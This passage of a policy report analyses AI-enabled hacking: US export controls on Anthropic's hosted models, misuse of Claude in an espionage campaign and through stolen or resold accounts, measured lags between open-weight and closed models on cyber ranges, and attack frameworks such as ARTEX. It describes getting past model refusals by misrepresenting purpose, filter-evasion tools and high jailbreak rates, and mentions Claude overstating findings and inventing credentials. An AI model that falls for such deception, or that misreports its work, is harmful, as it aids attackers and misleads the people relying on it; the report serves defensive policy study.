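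Anthropic later tested the claim by giving the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the one demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but outsiders could run most of those models themselves. Anthropic also showed the Amazon paper to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity.

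The government had some reason to worry about more than the flaws in the report, because Fable and Mythos shared a model. A broader jailbreak could have given any subscriber the abilities that Anthropic was reserving for its partners, but no one had shown such a jailbreak. If attackers could get the help demonstrated in the report from other models, cutting off Fable denied them very little of it.

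On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick eased the restrictions for the first time. It let Anthropic supply Mythos 5, without a licence, to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls on Fable stayed in place. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable, but the government knew who would be using it.

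On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also block more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Mythos 5 was available again to some American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad.

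*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, interprets the reversal as a sign that the restriction was hard to maintain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. One could also say that the government got what it asked for, since Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and promised to cooperate more closely on testing. The shutdown lasted less than three weeks, and nobody has produced evidence that it prevented an attack. It did show that a government can cut off worldwide access to a hosted model in an evening, which no government could do with a published model.

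*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The government was starting to influence who could use the leading models at launch, partly through requests that no statute required the companies to accept.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a rule. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those cases involved goods that crossed a border, whereas a hosted model, according to Tech Policy Press, gives users abroad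 access to a capability without giving them possession of the technology.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be controlling: the weights, the model's answers, or any use of the model. The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. Under the American "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights could easily fall under this rule. But a control on weights wouldn't affect ordinary customers, who never receive them.

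A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a customer's request counts as a release. BIS had treated cloud computing as outside its rules, and it said in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release.

The essay argues that the risk of distillation does not make using a hosted model equivalent to a release. It draws a comparison with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code that people write. According to the essay, there is no good reason for the law to be stricter about a conversation with a model that somebody might distil. The comparison seems sound, although distilling a model may be much more practical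 than the drafters of the rule imagined.

Another theory is that the model's answers are the export. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattack, so an answer explaining how to build such a tool might need a licence. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. However, the June letter named the models rather than any category of answer, so it covered requests for recipes as well as requests for exploits. To justify such a broad order on this theory, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

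The two provisions in the letter raised further problems. One covers military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter applied to citizens of every foreign country. The other lets agencies set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. This fits a new AI model better, but it does not settle whether using the model is an export.

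The government could have used sanctions law instead. It covers a wider range of transactions, and the Treasury has already used it to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia. But sanctions law exempts "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify. Export law has a related exception for software that a company has already distributed widely.

Some lawyers were more sympathetic to the government. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist for. On this view, officials who fear that foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities should stop the access first and settle the technical argument later. This is more persuasive as a reason for the government to have such a power than as evidence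 that Congress has already granted it.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. This suggests that the House thought existing law did not cover such use. Six days after the directive, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office to Lutnick, described it as a significant new application of export control powers. On 23 June Legion Legaltech, a legal-technology company, challenged the directive in court. The government lifted the controls a week later, before the courts had settled the matter.

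The legal doubt concerns what a government can force a company to do. Developers can still choose their own customers, and they have imposed most of the restrictions on hosted models so far. These voluntary restrictions are less open to legal challenge, but a company can lift them whenever it wants.

### Misuse of restricted services

The best-documented failure of these safeguards is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The company attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The roughly thirty targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did most of the tactical work, and people stepped in for a few important decisions. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

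Several protections had failed by then. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, but that restriction had not kept the group out. The model's trained refusals had not stopped the group either, because the operators misrepresented who they were and what the work was for. A security tester and a spy may ask for much the same help, and the model could not independently check which one was asking.

Monitoring did detect the activity, though late. Anthropic noticed it in mid-September and spent about ten days working out its extent. The company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and shared what it had learned with the authorities. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer would have seen the activity. The victims would have had to discover the intrusions themselves, and it would have been harder to connect the thirty targets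 to one operation.

Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented login details that did not work, so the group had to check its results. These errors probably limited the number of successful attacks as much as any safeguard did, and better models are likely to make fewer errors.

How much the ban hindered the attackers is harder to judge. They lost their accounts and some time, and their methods became known, but they kept their skills and the software they had built around the model, which they could presumably connect to another model. The ban had some value because the models they could run privately in late 2025 were weaker than Claude, but that value shrinks as open-weight models improve.

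Anthropic was also reporting on attackers it had caught itself. Some security researchers complained that its account left out the technical details others would need to check it or to look for the same activity on their own networks. A disclosed case is also little help in estimating how many campaigns a developer misses. Attackers who work slowly, use several services and make each request look ordinary would be less likely to appear in any report.

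A more ordinary way around identity checks is to buy access from someone who resells it. In 2024 the security firm Sysdig described thieves who stole companies' cloud credentials and used them to run hosted models, which could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using customers' stolen credentials to reach OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft, and of selling that access with tools for evading the filters. Microsoft said that people had used the service to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

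Other resellers open accounts themselves and pass requests along for people who can't or don't want to register. Either way, the developer's records show a genuine company or an invented customer, and nobody has checked the actual user. Banning one account may achieve little against a reseller with thousands. Chinese laboratories have been accused of using some 24,000 fake accounts to distil Claude, which, if true, shows how easy it can be to get accounts in bulk.

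Some safeguards still work after an account is resold, however. Requests pass through the developer's computers, so the filters apply, and the developer should notice if an account registered to a bank suddenly starts making the kinds of requests an attacker would. The smallest tiers are the easiest to protect in this way, because a developer can know two hundred organisations well enough to telephone them about unusual activity, which it can't do with hundreds of millions of subscribers. Resold accounts are therefore more likely to give a criminal the public version of a model than the version reserved for vetted defenders.

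### What the restrictions cost defenders

Defenders need many of the abilities that safeguards block. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* gives the example of a researcher who has to reproduce a known flaw to repair it. A filter can misclassify this as preparing an attack. When closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the break-in of July 2026, the company could fall back on an open-weight model, but a smaller organisation might not have had the hardware or staff to run one.

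Vetting solves this problem for organisations that have passed it. The first to be admitted tend to be large, with security teams and existing relationships with the developers. A regional hospital is unlikely to be among them, though it may still benefit, because a software company that finds a flaw in its own product can send the fix to every customer. But the hospital also has old equipment, unusual settings and custom programs written years ago, and no partner in a restricted programme is looking for flaws in those.

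Mythos 5 had been released only to vetted partners for defensive work, but the June shutdown cut them off for two weeks or more because of a report about Fable. On 14 June a group of security researchers published an open letter asking the government to reconsider. *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement by AI Village, which helped draft the letter, accepts that states have a right to regulate their companies but asks for a more transparent process. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that every AI model will have weaknesses that need repair, and asks whether the government may now shut a model down each time somebody reports one.

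The order applied equally to a British hospital and a Chinese intelligence agency, so allied governments lost access on the same terms as adversaries. Axios reports that this stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Elly Rostoum, a researcher at CEPA, concludes that allies who build their operations on American models depend on decisions in Washington that they have no meaningful way to appeal.

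Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disagrees with part of this. He argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been a legitimate response to a security concern or a disproportionate one, but that nobody should read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since Americans lost access to the models too. An ally planning for an emergency still has to allow for another interruption, whatever the reason. One precaution is to keep an open-weight model on its own computers, even a less capable one. The best ones available are often Chinese.

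## How long restrictions delay the spread, and what the delay is worth

An attacker who has to use an open-weight model instead of the best closed one loses some capability. Researchers measure the loss by how many months ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open-weight ones do now. For cyberattacks, most estimates in 2026 have been between four and eight months.

### Defining the lag

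To measure the lag, a tester picks a test and a score on it. Let C be the date on which a closed model first reached that score, and O the date on which an open-weight model first did. Then:

Lag = O − C

The measured lag between closed and open-weight models may depend on which test score is used to compare them. If no open-weight model has reached that score yet, testers know only that the lag is at least as long as the time since a closed model first reached it.

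The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The lag is two weeks shorter if it ends at the announcement rather than at the planned release of the weights.

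The delay for attackers may be shorter or longer than the lag between closed and open-weight models. Somebody with a stolen account may get a closed model's help long before any open-weight model can match it. A gang that downloads new weights may still need weeks to build an agent framework around them.

### The British and American tests of July 2026

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first measurement of the cyber lag between open-weight and closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models from the preceding months.

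One part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest called for more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the words and word parts a model reads and writes) per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

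The other part used The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about twenty machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about twenty hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when new.

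AISI therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months. It had found a lag of six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. When a run stalls, AISI also can't tell whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The difference matters to an attacker because a better agent framework might help with planning without any change to the model.

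The open-weight models were also cheaper. The table compares two pairs of models with similar results on the short tasks. The last column covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Model | One 100-million-token network run | One short task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (closed) | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $46 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 (closed) | about $85 | $12.50 |
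| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | $0.28 |

AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices, though it ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies. An attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs help with attacks that DeepSeek sometimes completes, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

AISI lists other limits. It did not tune its setup to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The simulated networks had no defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results also cover only hacking ability.

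The same month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript (CAISI, 2026). A model earns credit for each stage of an exploit, from crashing the browser to running the attacker's own code. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, above GLM-5.2's 24 but well below the most recent American models. It never reached the last stage, which gives an attacker control of the target, whereas the best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

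On The Last Ones test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. A criminal with an ordinary subscription would face those safeguards, and might get more help from Kimi K3.

### One success and equal reliability

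The lag measured on The Last Ones depends heavily on the choice of score. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the network. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, with its weights due by 27 July. If the score is a single complete attack, the lag is 100 days to Kimi K3's launch, or 111 days to the due date for its weights.

The lag is probably longer if it is measured by equal reliability. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed the network in three of ten runs, and a later version did so in six. Kimi K3 completed it in one run.

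Ten runs are too few to measure reliability precisely. A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time has about a 15 per cent chance of completing no more than one of ten runs, so Kimi K3 might be as reliable as the first version of Mythos Preview. It is very unlikely to be as reliable as the later version, because a model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time has only about a 1 in 600 chance of doing that badly.

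An attacker can partly make up for poor reliability by trying again. If each run has a 10 per cent chance of success and the runs are independent, 22 of them give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. With a 60 per cent chance per run, three are enough. The extra 19 runs cost only money in a simulation with nobody watching, but in a real company each failure is another chance for somebody to notice. The practical delay is therefore longer where defenders are paying attention.

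### Three results for GLM-5.3

In August, GLM-5.3 overtook Kimi K3 as the most concerning open-weight model. Three groups have compared it with earlier closed models and reached different estimates of how far it lags behind closed models.

Anthropic found the shortest delay. In its run of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). On that test, open-weight models took a little under five months to catch up, counting to the release of the weights. Anthropic also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The company has a commercial interest in drawing attention to a competitor's weak safeguards,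 but its result also implies that its own restricted model was less than five months ahead.

Epoch AI, which combines the results of many cyber tests into one index, found in October that GLM-5.3 scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the first closed model to get that far, in December 2025, which makes the lag about eight months (Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

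These results are consistent with each other if open-weight models catch up sooner on single skills than on long attacks, as AISI's July figures also suggest. But three results are too few to establish this pattern, and the tests differ in other ways too.

The lag in general ability is a poor guide to the lag in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average general lag since January 2026 at four months, which is shorter than its cyber figure. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which it judged similar to a December model overall but to a February model on cyber. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag was about three months in October 2025, so by that measure the gap has not been closing, even though AISI found a narrower gap on cyber.

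Differences between scores can also mislead when both models are close to the top of a test. In November the testing company Vals AI reported that DeepSeek's model completed an average of 73 per cent of the tasks in two simulated break-ins, while Daybreak, a model OpenAI offers only to trusted partners, completed 81 per cent (The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*). This eight-point gap may understate Daybreak's lead, because the remaining tasks may be the hardest. We also can't convert the gap into months of delay unless we know when closed models first scored 73 per cent.

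Another approach measures models by how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks they can do. Lyptus Research tested models on 291 hacking tasks and found that this time had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024 for the leading models. It also found that open-weight models were, by coincidence, about 5.7 months behind, so they can handle tasks roughly half as long.

The Lyptus study also found that a model can do much longer tasks when it is allowed to use more tokens. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.3-Codex went from tasks of 3.1 hours to tasks of 10.5 hours when the researchers raised its limit from two million tokens to ten million. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the usual rate. If open-weight models benefit as much, an attacker who uses five times as many tokens could do more with an old model than someone with the lower limit could do with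 the newest one. This doesn't close the gap between users with equal budgets, because those with the newest model can use more tokens too. But a model's standard test score may be a poor guide to what an attacker with a large token budget can do with it.

### The hardened network

Once several models could finish The Last Ones, AISI needed a harder test. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of a network that a company might use for sensitive research. The American security company SpecterOps helped design it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network had separate systems for office work, administration and research, and its computers had automatic protection. Unlike the earlier simulations, it had no planted route for the attacker to find. To succeed, a model had to recover a scrambled form of the research administrator's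 password, which can be used to log in to Windows systems.

AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage this (Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*), but on 1 December it announced that two had. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first, succeeding in all 11 runs it finished. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12. The median cost was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the newer model's median run took 15.4 hours (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026)). GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

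AISI gave many caveats. It had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections for passwords. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as describing this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise".

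Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and found that it could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 52 per cent on evading detection, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51. Zero Energy did not test evasion, and a company with a good security team relies on attackers being unable to evade detection.

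An open-weight model might do the same between January and May 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, five months after Mythos Preview (CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*). Adding AISI's lag of four to seven months gives a date between January and April. Epoch AI's estimate gives March or April, and an eight-month lag gives May. In December, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, assumed a lag of four to six months and said that open models would probably have comparable abilities "during 2027".

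AISI warned in July against using its figures this way, writing that its result was "not predictive" of whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The lag measures how quickly followers matched capabilities the leaders already had, and matching the next advances might need computing power or methods that the followers don't have. At least one follower, GLM-5.3, has since repeated the Mythos jump on one test, ExploitBench.

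The new American rule on remote computing could also make the next lag longer. If Moonshot's next flagship is delayed until mid-2027, one of the models most likely to match GPT-6 Astra will arrive after most of these dates. But AISI's forecasts for closed models were too cautious throughout 2026, and AISI repeatedly revised them upwards. Defenders would do better to plan for early 2027, even though a matching model may not arrive until the autumn.

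### How much of the lag comes from restrictions

Nobody has measured how long the lag between closed and open-weight models would be without any restrictions. The biggest cause of the lag is Anthropic and OpenAI's ordinary commercial decision to keep the weights of their best models private. If they published those weights at launch, the lag would be zero.

Chip controls may have lengthened the lag. By the rough arithmetic used earlier for algorithmic progress, halving a follower's computing power sets the follower back about five months, as long as many of the measured lags. But Chinese companies could rent chips abroad until the rule of November 2026, and AISI found that the cyber lag shrank while the controls were in force. Either the controls had little effect on that lag, or something else, such as distillation or better training methods, more than offset their effect.

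The limited release of Mythos Preview kept abilities like that model's out of ordinary Anthropic accounts for nine weeks, until Fable 5 came out. It did not obviously change the timing of GLM-5.3, although it may have made Mythos Preview harder to distil.

### The case for using the delay

Toner's argument for an "adaptation buffer" starts from the observation that a dangerous ability usually appears first in a few very expensive models, which gives the rest of the world a warning. This happened in April 2026, when Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do and AISI tested it. There would be no such warning if the first developer kept quiet, as a government laboratory might.

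Toner argues that the ability will spread whatever anyone does, because reproducing it keeps getting cheaper. A government that tried to stop this would have to control more and more people with less and less hardware, until it was policing ordinary computers. Toner concludes that when the ability first appears, a government should assume it has limited time before the ability spreads, and use that time to prepare.

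The delay helps defenders only if it is long enough for them to prepare. Five months is enough to search a large program for flaws, but not to replace a hospital's old equipment. Defenders also get little time between one delay and the next. GPT-6 Astra appeared within weeks of the release of GLM-5.3's weights, so defenders who had just run out of time to prepare for one level of ability were already preparing for the next.

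Preparation made during the delay must also remain useful after it ends. In cybersecurity it often can, because attackers can't exploit a flaw on a computer where it has been fixed. Defenders and attackers also use much the same skills to search for flaws, so whoever has the better model first can find them first. The case for delay is therefore stronger for hacking than for attacks where defenders have nothing comparable to fix.

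*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) divides preparation into avoiding harmful uses of AI, defending against them when they happen, and remedying the damage afterwards. For a hospital facing extortion, a law against paying ransoms might discourage the attack, software updates might block it, and tested backups might get the wards working again. Backups are especially useful when nobody knows what the next model will be able to do, because they help no matter which flaw the attacker used.

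Narayanan and Kapoor rely less on the buffer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, because a model often can't distinguish a harmful request from an innocent one. A persuasive email may be marketing or fraud, depending on who sends it and what the link does. Email filters and web browsers can check some of that, and they work against fraudulent messages whichever model or person wrote them. These defences don't depend on anyone estimating the lag correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that restricting models to a few companies makes society more fragile, since many organisations would then depend on the same few systems.

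Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell make the case for restricting capabilities in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023). They accept that restrictions often prevent more good uses than bad ones, and call this the "misuse-use tradeoff". But they argue that limits on a capability are justified when the possible harm is high, other measures are insufficient, and the limits can be narrow. Anderljung is also one of Bernardi's co-authors, so some researchers see restriction and adaptation as complementary.

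These conditions fit the limited release of Mythos Preview quite well. The possible harm was serious, software makers needed time to repair thousands of flaws, and Anthropic could name the organisations that needed access. The conditions fit a ban on all open-weight models much less well, because most such models pose no comparable danger. Restriction also preserves the option to publish later, whereas a developer can't withdraw a model it has already published.

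As a rough example, suppose attackers with a certain model would do $10 million of damage a month. A three-month delay saves $30 million even if defenders do nothing with the time. If they use it to halve the later damage, they save another $5 million in every month that follows. Six months after the delay ends, this preparation has saved as much as the delay, and the savings continue for as long as the repairs help. Most of the delay's long-term value therefore depends on what defenders do with it.

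### Whether defenders use the time

Some defenders clearly used the delay. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before malicious actors had a comparable model. AISI used frontier models to test its own cloud systems and found settings that it needed to correct. It notes that approaches that took more human effort gave more useful results, which suggests that access to a good model is not enough if an organisation's staff have no time to work with it.

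Software flaws have been fixed much more slowly than they have been found. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 per cent had been fixed (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026).

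The true share of repaired flaws may be higher, because some maintainers may have fixed a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. Others may have received their reports only recently. The count also gives trivial and disastrous flaws equal weight. Still, those numbers make it hard to conclude that defenders had nearly finished their repairs when GLM-5.3 was released.

AI has made the search cheap, but a maintainer, who may be a volunteer, still has to confirm each flaw and write a repair that doesn't break anything else. Then the repair has to reach users. A flaw is closed in time only if:

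time to find + time to repair + time to install < lag

Better models greatly shorten the first term and can help with the second, but the third depends on release schedules, hospital managers who can't switch off a scanner, and people who ignore update messages.

The repair can help an attacker during the last stage. Many developers publish the corrected code before users receive the update, and an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this with the Firefox browser. The model had up to 48 hours and only the information that was public on the day of each release.

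GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on all six versions that Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing to produce, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers had already spent more than $100,000 on preparation and earlier trials, so a newcomer could not have done this for $1,000. Someone who copied a finished setup might come close to that figure.

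The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed it on 27 October after the researchers reported it, which should make similar attacks harder. The same method failed against Chrome, even after about another $100,000 of computing. But Anthropic got a smaller version of GLM-5.3 to produce a Chrome exploit by giving it public information about two known flaws. According to Kumari, this took 20 minutes of a person's attention and cost $20.40.

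Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly, which is quick for the industry but slower than GLM-5.3. The NCSC now tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours.

Some people doubt that the delay was worth much. A few weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April. He expected more attacks, but thought they would look like existing trends speeding up. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it, and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for an expensive and turbulent change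 in how the industry handles software.

Even if GLM-5.3 has done little harm, Lambert's original argument has a gap, because Glasswing's partners had been searching for flaws for almost five months by the time the model's weights came out. If Mythos Preview had been released with open weights in April, attackers could have used it on software that nobody had checked with such a model. But the low rate of repair suggests that much of that software was no safer in August. Which of these matters more depends on whether maintainers repaired the most dangerous flaws first, which the total of 217 doesn't show.

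Haigh acknowledges that none of his advice is new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Organisations have known for years that they should install updates, protect administrators' accounts and test their backups, so those that still don't may not start just because they have a few more months of warning. For old systems that nobody can scan, update or monitor, even a long delay helps only if the owner uses it to replace them. The NCSC advises taking these systems offline.

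## Attack tools built on AI models and who has used them

Most estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones come from tests on simulated networks. In the autumn of 2026, security companies and governments began publishing detailed accounts of how attackers were using AI on real networks. Nearly all of these accounts involve agent frameworks, and ARTEX appears far more often than any other framework.

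### What a framework adds to a model

Security specialists often call an agent framework a "harness". In ARTEX, the user names a target and a goal. A planner then divides the work among several agents, which share a record of what they find, according to iTnews.

Experienced intruders know which tool suits which job and what to try when it fails. Whoever writes a framework also puts some of that know-how into its instructions and selection of tools, so a newcomer who downloads it has less to learn. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX*, Adam Meyers, who leads the tracking of attackers at the security company CrowdStrike, says that many would-be hackers used to have the intent but not the skill, and that now "you only need the intent to be successful". That is an exaggeration, since many attacks with these tools fail, but attackers clearly need less skill than before.

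People have long shared attack techniques as software. Metasploit, a free security-testing toolkit, has packaged known attacks since 2003, and both professional testers and criminals use it. HexStrike AI, which the developer Muhammad Osama released as open-source code in 2025, connects AI models to more than 150 existing security tools. In iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks*, Osama accepts the comparison with Metasploit but says his program also analyses each target and adapts its approach. Soon after its release, anonymous users on underground forums claimed to have used it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix network equipment, but nobody had independently tested the tool at that point. Google has since seen attackers use HexStrike in real intrusions.

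Frameworks weaken the restrictions on hosted models because users can swap one model for another. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) says that ARTEX can run on Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok or Kimi. A user banned by one developer can change a setting and continue with a different model. Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) reports Microsoft's warning that ARTEX also works with open models stripped of their protections. A single provider therefore cannot limit ARTEX with its own safeguards or see everything ARTEX does from its own records. Anthropic could connect the thirty or so targets of the 2025 espionage campaign because all the requests went through its systems. With ARTEX, an investigator might need records from several companies in at least two countries, and some of the activity may have left no records with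 any developer.

None of the four control points described earlier covers a framework. A framework is ordinary code, tiny compared with a model's weights, and it can run on a cheap rented server while the model runs elsewhere. Building one takes no special chips, and ARTEX appears to be the work of a single engineer. Phil Zimmermann likewise wrote the first version of PGP largely by himself, so the encryption precedent fits frameworks better than frontier models.

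### ARTEX after its author withdrew it

A Chinese security engineer who goes by Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. The engineer described it there as a tool for personal learning and research, and told users not to try it on real websites or systems. The FBI says attackers were using it by August. CrowdStrike reported its use against South Korean banks on 7 October, and the engineer took the code down the next day.

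By then other people had copied ARTEX. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026) reports that the company Infrawatch found more than 130 variants in November. Infrawatch also saw the number of ARTEX servers rise sharply early that month, weeks after the original disappeared. The original had a Chinese interface, but other developers have since published versions in several languages.

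The security company Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX control panels, 1,608 of them live and open to the internet (IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026)). The number of attackers is uncertain because some of these systems may belong to authorized testers, and the count excludes systems behind a firewall. In November the Chinese security company ThreatBook said it owned ARTEX and began selling a "Pro" version. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks.

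The engineer acted within three months of publication, faster than most governments could have, but this made little visible difference. China's draft export rules from October might not have helped much either, because they exempt technology already in the public domain, which probably includes ARTEX.

### A probable lone operator, extortion crews and state groups

The South Korean attacks ran from late September to early October. CrowdStrike found a server the attacker had left open, which contained an ARTEX installation and records of sessions with AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that ARTEX ran mainly on a DeepSeek model, and that the attacker also used GLM-5.3, Grok 4.6 and Anthropic's Claude Code. The attacker asked Claude where to find buyers for stolen Korean data.

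In another session, the user asked Claude to write a CV for a security researcher. CrowdStrike thinks the personal details in it are probably the attacker's own, which would make the suspect a 26-year-old in Guangdong province (The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026)). A man who answered the phone number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter. CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker motivated by money, and it has not linked the activity to any known group.

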